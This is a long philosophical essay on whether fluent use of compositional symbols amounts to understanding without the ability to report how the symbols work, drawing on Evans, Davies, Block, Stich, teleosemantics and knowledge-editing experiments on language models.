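# Does competent use of compositional symbols amount to understanding when the user cannot report how they work?

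## What it means to use, understand and report on compositional symbols

Symbols are compositional when the meaning of a combination depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together. Words, numerals, logical notation and many road signs are examples. People use such symbols fluently but mostly cannot explain how they work. Researchers have looked for similar combinations in birdsong and the gestures of other primates. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, routinely produce sentences that nobody has written before. Philosophers disagree about whether a user understands the symbols if it uses the combinations correctly but cannot report how they work.

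An English speaker who hears for the first time that the new librarian is easy to please knows at once that other people do the pleasing. If she hears instead that the new librarian is eager to please, she knows that the librarian does it. The two sentences differ only in their adjective. If asked how the words produce this difference, she will probably answer that "easy" and "eager" mean different things, which is true but explains very little. She also accepts "the librarian's eagerness to please" and balks at "the librarian's easiness to please", but again cannot say why. Experts have struggled to explain the same contrast. According to Inference's *More Aspects of Aspects*, neither of the early theories of grammar by Noam Chomsky, the linguist who founded the modern study of syntax, could account for it.

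### Compositionality, productivity and systematicity

In this debate, a symbol is anything that stands for something else and that a user can combine with other symbols. The principle of compositionality is usually formulated as the claim that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes this formulation as its reference point. Structure matters as much as vocabulary, since "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same three words but describe different events. The encyclopedia illustrates the idea with a toy grammar in which one rule joins the nouns "book" and "thieves" into a noun phrase, and another joins that phrase to the verb "steal" to form the sentence "Book thieves steal". A compositional account of meaning follows the same steps,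 working out the meaning of "book thieves" and then combining it with the meaning of "steal".

Some expressions are hard to treat this way. To "pull strings" is to use one's influence, and neither "pull" nor "strings" has that meaning alone. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that one can also "pull legal strings", where "legal" keeps its ordinary meaning, so even here the parts contribute something to the meaning of the whole.

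Productivity is the ability to produce and interpret expressions one has never encountered. The Stanford entry gives the example of a sentence that begins "A book thief will steal a short book before a long book" and goes on to give a reason involving large coats. Almost everyone can understand it, though hardly anyone has read it before. By contrast, a person who has never come across the word "lugubrious" needs someone to explain it. Compositionality accounts for the difference. If the meaning of a sentence depends only on its words and the rules for combining them, a reader who knows both already has everything she needs to understand it. The supply of such sentences has no obvious limit. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a series that grows from "It's raining" to "She knows that it's raining" to "He believes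 that she knows that it's raining".

Systematicity means that a user who can handle "dogs chase cats" can also handle "cats chase dogs". It relies only on connections between abilities that a speaker actually has, not on any appeal to infinity. It is unclear how far systematicity extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, asks whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". Systematicity also doesn't prove compositionality, since a speaker might work out a new sentence partly by analogy with whole sentences she already understands.

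In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple linked units. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". If knowing English were like memorizing a phrase book, with every sentence a separate entry, some people would understand only one of the two. The best explanation, Fodor and Pylyshyn held, is that a person's mental representations of the two sentences share their parts and differ only in arrangement. Likewise, anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can think that cats chase dogs, so they concluded that thoughts too must have parts that the mind can reuse.

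Connectionist networks seemed to have no such parts. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting dilemma: either a network fails to be systematic and is a poor model of the mind, or it succeeds by implementing a classical symbol system and so offers no alternative to one. David Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much, since it rests on features that all networks have, including those that everyone agrees could implement a symbol system. Robert Hadley observed that a programmer could build a classical symbol system with gaps in its systematicity, so symbols do not guarantee systematicity either.

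Language models have reopened the question because they can handle new sentences and recombine familiar ones. According to the Stanford entry, if they turn out to do this without compositional processing, then productive and systematic behaviour is weaker evidence of such processing, in people as well as in machines, than its defenders thought.

### Use, structure, history and report

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four things as one: whether a user uses the symbols correctly, what mechanism inside the user produces that result, how the mechanism arose, and what the user can report about it.

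Correct use is the part an observer can check. The speaker interprets "the librarian is easy to please" correctly, and she will do as well with "the judge is easy to bribe". For this question, competence means reliably using and interpreting symbols correctly, including in combinations the user has not met before. Linguists often use the word differently. Inference's *On Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* explains that, for Chomsky, a native speaker's competence is what he knows, not what he says, so his definition already refers to something inside the speaker.

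People can use compositional symbols in the same way while processing them differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes "process compositionality", where a person computes the meaning of the whole from the parts, from "outcome compositionality", where her behaviour merely looks as if she did. "Better late than never" has a compositional analysis, but most speakers may just remember the phrase. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) illustrate the general point with two exam candidates who have identical track records, although only one grasps how the ideas in the subject connect, and the difference shows when they face unfamiliar questions.

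Machines raise the same difficulty. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes how Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on data with random labels. The networks fitted the labels perfectly, which they could only do by memorising them, because random labels contain no pattern. Networks of the same design, trained on data with real structure, did well on cases outside the training set. We therefore cannot tell from a network's design or a perfect score on its training data whether it has memorised the answers or found a pattern.

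How a user acquired an ability is a further question. Someone who learned English as a small child and someone who learned it from grammar lessons at thirty may interpret the same sentences in much the same way. The question also applies to much simpler users, such as those in signalling games. In these games, a sender observes a state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver acts on it, and both gain when the act suits the state. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes models in which receivers learn from the separate components of a message, and argues that genuine compositional understanding evolves in them. Nobody expects these receivers to explain themselves, and part of the philosophical dispute is whether "understanding" is the right word for what they have acquired.

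A report is the user's own account of how she uses or understands the symbols. People constantly rely on such accounts to judge one another, and Queloz and Beckmann suggest they do so because asking someone to state the principle behind an answer is quicker than watching her perform for a year. They treat the ability to explain as a sign of understanding, not as understanding itself, and allow that a person's grasp of a subject may stay tacit up to a point. A failure to report can also have causes unrelated to the ability in question. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) imagine a language model whose training never included the word "grammatical". Its knowledge of linguistic structure would be unchanged, but it could not answer the question "Is this sentence grammatical?"

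### Meaning, structure and process

Reports also differ in what they are about. The speaker can report well what her sentence means, which is that it takes little to satisfy the new librarian. She cannot report its structure, the grammatical relation that makes the librarian the one whom others please. She also cannot report the process, meaning whatever her brain did in the half second after she heard the words. An article in The New York Review of Books attributes to Chomsky the view that speakers are normally not consciously aware of the structures beneath their sentences or the operations on those structures, and that linguists have to infer both from what speakers can do.

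People can sometimes report the structure of an expression, or the process they used to handle it, without being able to report its meaning. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" makes no sense, but English speakers can report that it is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not. The man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for characters he cannot read, could describe every step of his procedure but not the meaning of any of his answers. People can also report structure without knowing the process, as when a linguist correctly describes the structure of "easy to please" but knows no more than anyone else about what went on in her head when she heard it.

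Saying that a user "cannot say how the symbols work" could mean that the user cannot explain what the symbols mean or cannot describe the internal processes behind their use. People's ignorance of their own brain processes does not support the argument that understanding requires a grasp of meaning. Similarly, a language model's ability to paraphrase a sentence well is not evidence that it can describe its own workings.

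### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or symbol. The network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. In a typical design, each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For example, a unit with inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.3 and a constant of zero passes on 0.7. These outputs are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for each input. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. Large models have billions of weights, and some have trillions.

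Developers set a network's weights by training it, not by writing them by hand. They start with a network that predicts badly and show it text, currently trillions of tokens. After each batch, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the tokens that actually came next would have received higher probabilities. Most current models use a design called the transformer. Its distinctive component, attention, lets the activations at one position in the text draw on those at another. For example, Russin and colleagues describe a verb's position drawing in information about its direct object. Developers do not specify in advance which information attention should draw on; the network learns this during training too.

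After this first stage, developers fine-tune the model, training it further to follow instructions and often, as Griffiths and colleagues describe, to work through problems in explicit written steps. Fine-tuning makes it harder to interpret anything a model writes about itself. A fluent explanation of how it parsed a sentence might depend on the parsing, but it might equally depend on grammar textbooks in the training text or on fine-tuning that rewarded such answers.

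Researchers can use these probabilities to study a model without asking it anything. They multiply the probabilities of successive tokens to get the probability of the whole sequence, called its string probability. If a model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.001 as the first word, "chase" 0.02 after "dogs", and "cats" 0.1 after "dogs chase", the string probability of "dogs chase cats" is two in a million.

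Hu and colleagues treat a string's probability as depending on both how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the string expresses it grammatically. A low probability therefore doesn't by itself show that a model treats a sentence as ungrammatical. GPT-2, an early language model, gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", probably because people on Earth seldom mention several moons. Researchers therefore compare sentences in minimal pairs, which carry nearly the same message and differ in a single error.

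A model's activations offer a different kind of evidence. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a sentence, such as whether it is grammatical, from these activations. But the probe might pick up string probability instead. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests for this by training probes on a set of improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability alone should then fall to chance on new sentences.

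Language models are in some ways easier to study than people. Anyone with access to the weights can record every activation, and a developer can in principle know exactly what text a model was trained on, whereas nobody has a complete record of what a child heard. But models are also harder to study in one respect, because their ordinary sentences and their statements about those sentences come from the same process of predicting tokens.

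### The question

The question is whether competent use of compositional symbols is enough for understanding them when the user cannot report how they work. It leaves aside whether being able to explain them is valuable, and whether it is good evidence of understanding, as it often is. The question concerns understanding the symbols themselves, not the theory behind them. Few people would say that a speaker fails to understand "the librarian is easy to please" because she could not pass an examination in syntax. It is hard to say what she has that a phrase book lacks, and whether an animal or a language model could have it too.

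Philosophers have given four main answers. The first is that competence amounts to understanding when it has shared internal causes, so that the same state of the user helps produce its handling of every sentence containing "chase". The second is that an ability can amount to understanding because of how it developed. A related view, close to Robert Brandom's account of understanding as practical mastery, is that understanding consists in being trained in a practice whose members correct one another's use of the symbols. The fourth view, which conflicts with the other three, is that understanding requires awareness, so a user with no conscious grasp of meaning or structure does not understand, however well it performs.

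## Understanding as shared causes behind many sentences

If understanding a language means interpreting many sentences through the same internal causes, then a fluent speaker understands it and someone who has only memorised a phrase book does not, even when both give the right meaning for every sentence in the book. The fluent speaker does not have to be able to describe those causes or even know that she has them.

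The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a difficulty for any such view in 1970. Chomsky had explained people's speech by rules that they know but cannot state. According to Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Quine replied that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, and asked what could make one of them the set that guides a speaker who can state none of them. Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, offered an answer in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), using a language small enough that one can count everything in it.

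### Ten names and ten predicates

Evans's language has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". The name "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. For example, "Fa" means that John is bald.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes two theories of what 100 sentences mean, each sentence combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. The first theory has 100 statements, each giving the meaning of one sentence. The second has only twenty-one: ten for whom the names refer to, ten for what the predicates apply to, and a rule that a sentence is true exactly when its predicate applies to the person named. The theories agree on what each sentence means, so a speaker who interprets all 100 correctly fits both.

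Evans replied to Quine that the theories imply different things about causes. He took a theory of meaning to describe a speaker's dispositions, which he understood in a "full-blooded" sense, as internal states that cause her responses. She has 100 such states if the list describes her correctly, but only twenty, one for each word, if the word-by-word theory does. In that case, two states together cause her response to any sentence, and each state helps cause her responses to ten sentences. When "a" is joined to a predicate she knows, for example, her state for "a" disposes her to judge that the sentence is true exactly when John is what the predicate says. Evans called having such states tacit knowledge.

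Suppose a teacher explains three sentences to both kinds of speaker: "Fa" (John is bald), "Ga" (John is happy) and "Fb" (Harry is bald). The word-by-word speaker can now interpret "Gb", which nobody has explained to her, because she has a state for "G" and a state for "b". The list speaker cannot interpret "Gb" because he has no entry for it. If the teacher explains every sentence that contains "a" or "F", that makes nineteen sentences, since "Fa" contains both. Together they include all twenty words, and comparing them reveals what each word contributes.

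| Event | List speaker | Word-by-word speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher explains "Fa", "Ga" and "Fb" | Understands 3 sentences | Understands 4, including "Gb" |
| The teacher explains all sentences containing "a" or "F" | Understands 19 | Understands all 100 |
| The teacher adds an eleventh name, "k", and explains only "Fk" | Gains 1 sentence | Gains 10 |
| An injury destroys one internal state | Loses 1 sentence | Loses 10 |

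The injury in the last row might remove the word-by-word speaker's state for "F". She would lose "Fa", "Fb" and the other eight sentences about baldness, and keep the remaining ninety. A list speaker could lose the same ten only if ten separate injuries happened to strike exactly those entries. If people tend to lose all the sentences containing a given word at once, that is strong evidence that they are not list speakers. Russin and colleagues note that the test with a new name closely resembles the tests of generalisation that researchers now give neural networks.

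### Learning, forgetting and changing one's mind

Evans uses the way a speaker learned a language as evidence about her present states, but he does not claim that understanding requires learning in a certain way. Suppose a surgeon gave a woman all twenty states overnight. On Evans's account she would have the same tacit knowledge as people who took months to acquire it, although philosophers who think that history partly constitutes meaning would disagree. A man might also learn the language word by word, work out and memorise the meanings of all 100 sentences, and then forget what the separate words mean. The way he learned would suggest that he was a word-by-word speaker, but he would now be a list speaker, and testing him with an eleventh name would reveal this.

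Patterns of loss can mislead as well. The philosopher Martin Davies imagined a speaker who stores the 100 meanings separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an essay on the philosophy blog In the Space of Reasons, recounts the case. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive. We can picture one kind flowing along the rows, which correspond to names, and the other along the columns, which correspond to predicates. If the supply to the first row fails, the speaker loses every sentence about John at once, just as if she had lost the name "a". But she is still a list speaker, because what she loses depends on how nutrients reach the cells, not on the information stored in them.

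Davies therefore looked at how speakers revise their interpretations. Suppose a speaker who took "Fa" to be about John learns that it is about James. If she has a single state for "a", correcting it changes her interpretation of the ten sentences that contain "a". If she has the grid instead, the correction changes one cell, and she still takes "Ga" to be about John.

Revision can also distinguish between two theories that both proceed word by word. The theory with twenty-one statements has a separate rule for combining a name with a predicate. A rival theory drops that rule and includes instructions for combining in each predicate's entry. Under the entry for "F", joining it to any name makes a sentence that is true exactly when the person named is bald. This leaves twenty statements, and Davies asks in the title of his 1987 paper whether "a five per cent difference" can matter. Both theories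 predict the same patterns in how speakers learn and forget words. But suppose a speaker discovers that "Fa" means that John used to be bald, because putting a predicate before a name signals the past. If she has one state for combining words, she can revise it once and reinterpret all 100 sentences, but if each predicate has its own instructions for combining, a change to "F" affects only ten.

The blog essay doubts that revision settles the matter, since someone might invent a new arrangement of nutrients that also mimics the right pattern of revision. It adds that Davies never fully explains what makes a process sensitive to information rather than merely causal. The doubt about revision is reasonable, but it concerns certainty more than evidence. Quine's difficulty seemed insoluble because the rival rules gave the same result for every sentence. But the rules differ in what they imply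 about how a speaker gains, loses and corrects sentences, and ruling out far-fetched alternatives one at a time is normal in any science that studies hidden causes.

### Block's lookup table

A list speaker can manage Evans's language because it has only 100 sentences. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that handles ordinary conversation in the same way. Its memory contains every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and replies with its next line. The number of conversations is finite but enormous. With only 100 sensible remarks at each of twenty turns, the machine would have to store 10<sup>40</sup> of them. Nobody could build it, but Block's argument requires only that it is conceivable.

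The machine would converse like an intelligent person without being intelligent. Block uses it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to defend the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in intelligence. Block gives a simpler example from bodily movement, where the same motions could be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause.

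If understanding depends on shared causes, Block's machine also shows that using new words correctly is not enough for understanding. The stored conversations would include some in which a teacher introduces the name "k", explains "Fk", and then asks about "Gk". The machine would answer correctly and so pass Evans's test with a new name. We could discover that each answer has its own entry only by examining the machine's memory or damaging part of it.

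In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its internal processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone with poetry that a friend whispers to him. The comparison is apt because the words are not the suitor's own, but we know that only because we know where they come from, which is a fact about their causes. If the whispering were inaudible, his beloved could not tell from the poetry alone that the words were someone else's.

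### What the word-by-word theory explains

Philosophers wanted theories of meaning to explain how people with finite abilities can learn a language in a finite time and then understand sentences they have never heard. Wright agrees that patterns of learning and loss would be significant evidence about this, but asks why they should favour a theory about meaning. One could keep the plain list of 100 meanings and add that a single neural state helps cause the speaker's competence with every sentence containing "a". This added claim is about the brain and does not mention John, reference or meaning, but combined with the list it predicts that she will lose her competence with those sentences together.

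The philosopher Alexander Miller replies that if a theory has to produce the right meanings for sentences, it is a theory of meaning, whatever vocabulary it uses. An example supports this reply. Suppose the speaker learns that "P" means tall, and then hears "Pa". The list has no entry for "Pa", and we cannot predict what she will take it to mean just from the claim that some neural state is involved with "a". We have to add that this state makes her interpretations concern John, which puts the meaning of "a" back into the theory.

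Another of Wright's objections is harder to answer. Evans ascribes twenty states to the speaker, but the theory he prefers has twenty-one statements. The extra statement is the rule for combining words. No state corresponds to it, because a speaker with the twenty dispositions already combines names and predicates correctly. Yet without that rule, the theory cannot be used to derive the meaning of any sentence. Davies's revision test may help, since it offers a way to look for a separate cause of this combining. Wright also objects that Evans defines knowing a name by what a speaker does with predicates she knows, and knowing a predicate by what she does with names she knows. He grants that this matches our ordinary idea of understanding a word, but expects a description of a disposition not to presuppose what it is meant to explain.

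He also finds Evans's account hard to reconcile with how philosophers work. If it were right, they would need data on how people learn and lose language before they could decide which categories of word to recognise. In practice, they have relied on fluent speakers' judgements about meaning and taken most of their categories from logic.

Wright himself suggests treating a theory of meaning like an explanation of how homing pigeons navigate. We could first work out a program that turns what a pigeon can sense into a direction to fly, then try to discover how its nervous system carries out that program. We wouldn't conclude that pigeons believe the statements in the program. A theory of meaning could likewise specify how to get from a sentence's structure to its meaning, leaving biologists to find out how people do it. The states they find would not have to correspond one to one with words.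 Wright admits that philosophers still need to explain what it is for a system to "embody" information. But his looser requirement suits brains and neural networks better than Evans's, since in both a single cell or unit may help process many different words.

### States cut off from a person's beliefs

Evans denied that tacit knowledge is belief or knowledge in the ordinary sense. His example, which Wright develops, is a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. The rat can only avoid the food, though we might casually say it believes the food is poisonous. A person with that belief can use it in countless ways, such as keeping the food from her family, serving it to an enemy, or eating a little every day to build up resistance. A speaker's state for "a" is as limited as the rat's, because she can use it only to produce and interpret sentences containing "a".

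The philosopher Stephen Stich had already named such states "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). They help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from Bela Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye, with a patch of one copy shifted sideways. They saw the patch floating in front of or behind the other dots. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but they could report only the depth.

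Stich argues that beliefs differ from subdoxastic states in two ways. People can normally become conscious of what they believe, and they can combine any belief with others to reach new conclusions. He illustrates the second difference with a grammatical rule, r. Suppose your brain stores r and uses it whenever you listen to someone speak, and you also believe that if r is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because you cannot use the stored rule in your reasoning. A linguist who believed r would draw the conclusion at once.

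The two differences do not always occur together. In an experiment by E. H. Hess, men judged a photograph of a girl more attractive when her pupils had been enlarged, but could not say why. Stich concedes that some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked. He still denies that they believed the pupils were larger, mainly because they could not have used that information in reasoning about anything else. A later blog post with the same title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers a person who would consciously judge that a grammatical principle is true but is not disposed to draw conclusions from it. We would probably call that person irrational, but we would not say the same of an ordinary speaker who fails to draw conclusions from the grammar in her brain. This suggests that conscious access matters to belief in its own right.

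The 2020 essay concludes that tacit knowledge isn't any form of knowledge, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts. This seems right about the word "knowledge", and Evans largely agreed. But it does not follow that a speaker with tacit knowledge fails to understand. When somebody tells her "Gb", her states for "G" and "b" lead her to believe that the sentence means that Harry is happy. She can use that belief to congratulate Harry, to doubt the person who told her, or to mislead someone else. A defender of shared causes can therefore hold that she understands because she can reason freely with her beliefs about sentences, and those beliefs come from states that the sentences have in common. The defence is less secure for a language model, since it is not obvious that a model can use its interpretation of a sentence in so many ways.

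### Davies's conditions and neural networks

In 1990 Davies set out conditions for tacit knowledge with neural networks in mind. Budding explains that he wanted something between two extremes. A program with a database of rules, which it looks up as it works, has explicit knowledge of them. A system whose behaviour merely fits a rule may have nothing inside it that corresponds to the rule. Tacit knowledge lies between the two, and Davies gave three conditions for it:

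- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs represent something, so that we can group them by meaning. In Evans's language, the ten sentences containing "a" are all about John.
- **Causal systematicity:** one internal mechanism helps to handle all the cases that share a pattern of meaning. The same mechanism would take part in interpreting all ten sentences about John.
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs in such a group share a physical property that sets the mechanism going. In Evans's language this could be the shape of the letter "a". Davies is not using "syntactic" here to mean grammatical.

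The list speaker meets the condition of semantic description. Each of her sentences about John contains the letter "a", but she has no single mechanism that responds to that letter.

Davies thought that many neural networks lack syntactic structure. They use distributed representation, in which a word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing ensures that they activate the same mechanism, so the network isn't causally systematic either. This oddly puts a network that copes well with new sentences in the same class as Block's lookup table.

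Budding replies that language models need only meet a weaker condition. A model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. In a made-up example with three numbers, "coffee" might be (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) in one phrase and (0.7, 0.4, 0.1) in another, while "violin" is (−0.5, 0.1, 0.9). The two lists for "coffee" differ, but are much closer to each other than to the list for "violin". Budding argues that this closeness lets the model recognise similar inputs and send them through the same processing.

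For a repeated word, Budding may not need the weaker condition of closeness. A transformer starts by giving each token the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, and the surrounding words alter that list only in later layers. Closeness matters more for inputs that mean the same but look different, such as "sofa" and "couch". Even there, it cannot establish tacit knowledge on its own, because a program that memorised thousands of sentences and answered each new one by copying the nearest would also depend on closeness. Budding's case therefore rests on causal systematicity, which researchers have to test by changing something inside a model and seeing which of its answers change.

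### Editing a fact inside a language model

Kevin Meng and colleagues had carried out such an experiment in 2022 on early language models such as GPT-J, and Budding uses their results as her main evidence. They first looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", which it normally completed with "Paris", and disrupted its activations until it no longer did so. They then restored the activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. The most important activations were in the middle of the network, in the layers that alternate with a transformer's attention layers and process each position in the text separately.

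Meng and colleagues suggested that such a layer works like an index. The pattern for "Eiffel Tower" acts as a key, and the layer outputs information about the tower, including its location. To test this, they calculated and made a small change to one layer's weights so that the same key would lead to "Rome". They then asked the model about the tower's location using different wording, and about unrelated things.

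If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have affected only the targeted sentence. If all its answers about the tower's location had one internal cause, the edit should have changed all of them and no others. The results were much closer to the second pattern. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated answers unchanged. Budding concludes that the layer acts as a kind of common cause. She regards this as preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

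Part of that evidence looked weaker after Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023. They found that edits elsewhere in the network succeeded about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be stored, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored at that spot. Budding suggests that the common cause may extend over several layers, or that the network may have more than one copy of it. Single units also often take part in many unrelated processes, which might explain why some edits changed answers that should have stayed the same.

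The experiment also concerns facts about the world rather than the meanings of words. Finding a shared cause behind several ways of saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris does not show that all sentences containing "chase" have a shared cause. To show that, researchers would have to alter whatever the model associates with "chase" and check that its interpretation changed in the same way whether dogs, cats or detectives did the chasing.

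Facts are useful as a test case because they have consequences. If the Eiffel Tower were in Berlin, a person walking to it might pass the Brandenburg Gate, and Budding reports that a model edited to place the tower there wrote just that. Larger tests had less encouraging results. In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong, Wu and colleagues changed facts such as who the British prime minister is, then asked questions that depended on them, such as whom the prime minister is married to. The edited models usually repeated the new fact correctly but did very badly on the dependent questions. Cohen, Biran and colleagues reported in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that editing methods did not change related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

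An edited fact that changes the model's answers about the tower but not its conclusions about anything else is more like Stich's stored grammatical rule than like a belief. But the models did better when the new fact was in the prompt, and could often work out what followed from it. This suggests that the editing causes much of the problem, so the failures after editing do not show that the facts the models learned in training are equally isolated.

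## Understanding as the product of a learning history

The woman who got her language overnight from a surgeon has every internal state that Evans looked for, but none of those states has ever helped her deal with anything. Some philosophers hold that her words do not yet mean what other people's words mean, because the content of a state (what it is about) depends partly on its past. If they are right, a speaker's history helps make her states count as understanding, as well as being evidence of what is inside her.

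This view starts with the meaning of thoughts. "Elvis once visited Paris" presumably means what it does because speakers associate it with a certain thought, but *Teleosemantics* (2016) points out that we then have to explain what makes the thought true or false. One answer is that thoughts are about whatever causes them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) recounts Jerry Fodor's objection to this answer. Suppose a horse in poor light sets off the brain state that dogs normally set off. If the state is about whatever causes it, it means something like "dog, or horse in poor light", so taking the horse for a dog would not count as a mistake.

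A theory of content needs a standard by which a state can be wrong, and measuring how much information the state carries does not provide one. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches left for things on her right, although her visual states carry as much information as before. Historical theories look for the standard in the past.

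### How a state gets its content

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave learning the central role in his account of how states come to represent things, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A state indicates something if the two reliably occur together. A young jay may have a brain state that occurs whenever it sees orange-and-black wings, which in its surroundings nearly always belong to monarch butterflies. At first the state has no effect on what the jay eats. Then the jay eats a monarch, which is poisonous, and vomits. Because the state indicates monarchs, learning now connects it to avoidance. Dretske calls this recruitment, and it gives the state the function of indicating monarchs. If the jay later avoids a different butterfly with similar wings, the state misrepresents that butterfly as a monarch.

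Dretske separates what triggers a behaviour from what explains why the trigger has that effect. The sight of wings triggers the jay's avoidance, but the earlier bad meal explains why it does. He also requires the learning to be the animal's own. A moth dives when it hears a bat because of an evolved reflex, so on his view the meaning of its internal state does not explain why that particular moth dives.

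Ruth Millikan, who began developing her theory in 1984, gives evolution a much larger role. A thing's proper function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have them. A thing can have a proper function that it rarely performs. The proper function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though most never do. Words have proper functions too. Jacob, in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, describes her approach as a way of explaining why people keep reproducing conventional signs. English speakers still say "dog" because the word has often helped them and their hearers deal with dogs.

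A new combination of symbols seems to be a problem for any such theory because it has no past. Millikan's treatment of honeybees suggests an answer. A bee returning to the hive performs a dance whose angle and length correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. The watching bees find the nectar only if the correspondence holds. Even if no bee has performed a particular dance before, it belongs to a system whose long history determines where the nectar has to be for the dance to be correct. Likewise, a speaker who hears "the judge is easy to bribe" for the first time needs a history only with its words and with the way English combines them.

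Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), widens the range of histories that count. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that Shea recognises natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to the survival of an individual organism or system. Each can stabilise a behaviour, making it persist because of some outcome, which then counts as success. For example, frogs still snap at little black flying things because such things have usually been food, so a frog that catches an inedible pellet has failed, however accurately it struck.

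Theorists can agree about a state's history and still disagree about what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, according to Karen Neander, certain states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects, even though toads have these states because such objects were often flies. History therefore determines content only given a rule for deriving content from history, and philosophers have not agreed on that rule.

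None of these theories requires a user to be aware of the history or of the structure it produced. A frog doesn't know why its ancestors thrived. A woman who learned "easy" at three has forgotten how she learned it, but the learning still has its effects. She could even be wrong about where she learned a word and still mean the same thing by it.

But having states with content is not enough for understanding. Few people would say that a toad understands anything about flies in the way a speaker understands a sentence. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that some language models have internal states about the world, but explicitly leaves open whether those models understand language. The historical view therefore has to require both that the user handles the symbols competently and that this competence comes from states that acquired suitable contents through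 their history.

### What next-word training selects for

A language model's learning history begins with text. Suppose the training text contains "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", and the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2 after the first five words. The learning algorithm typically measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. If a small change to the weights raises the probability to 0.25, the error falls to about 1.39. The error depends on which word the text contains, not on which city is Poland's capital, so if the text had said "Kraków", the algorithm would have raised the probability of "Kraków".

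Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as a form of selection, in which weights that reduce the error persist, much as traits that help an animal to reproduce do. They see no reason why it should matter to content that mutations are random while the training algorithm changes weights in a direction that lowers the error. By contrast, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) holds that language models arose without anything resembling the perceptual, developmental or evolutionary processes thought to produce representation in animals. This is a fair description of how unusual the models are. On Shea's theory, though, a system without senses or an evolutionary history can still represent things if feedback has shaped its behaviour, depending on which outcomes the feedback responded to.

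Williams shows what this implies by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while and people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the next word. Next-word training stabilised the behaviour of producing probable words, so on Williams's reading a model with no other training has the task of prediction, and its "Warsaw" is not a mistake.

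Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's theory to one algorithm for producing embeddings and reaches a similar conclusion, that the embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. He adds that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of their contents, much as changes in a bee's dance correspond to changes in the location of nectar. An embedding for "dog" could therefore belong to a meaningful system even though that system is about words rather than dogs.

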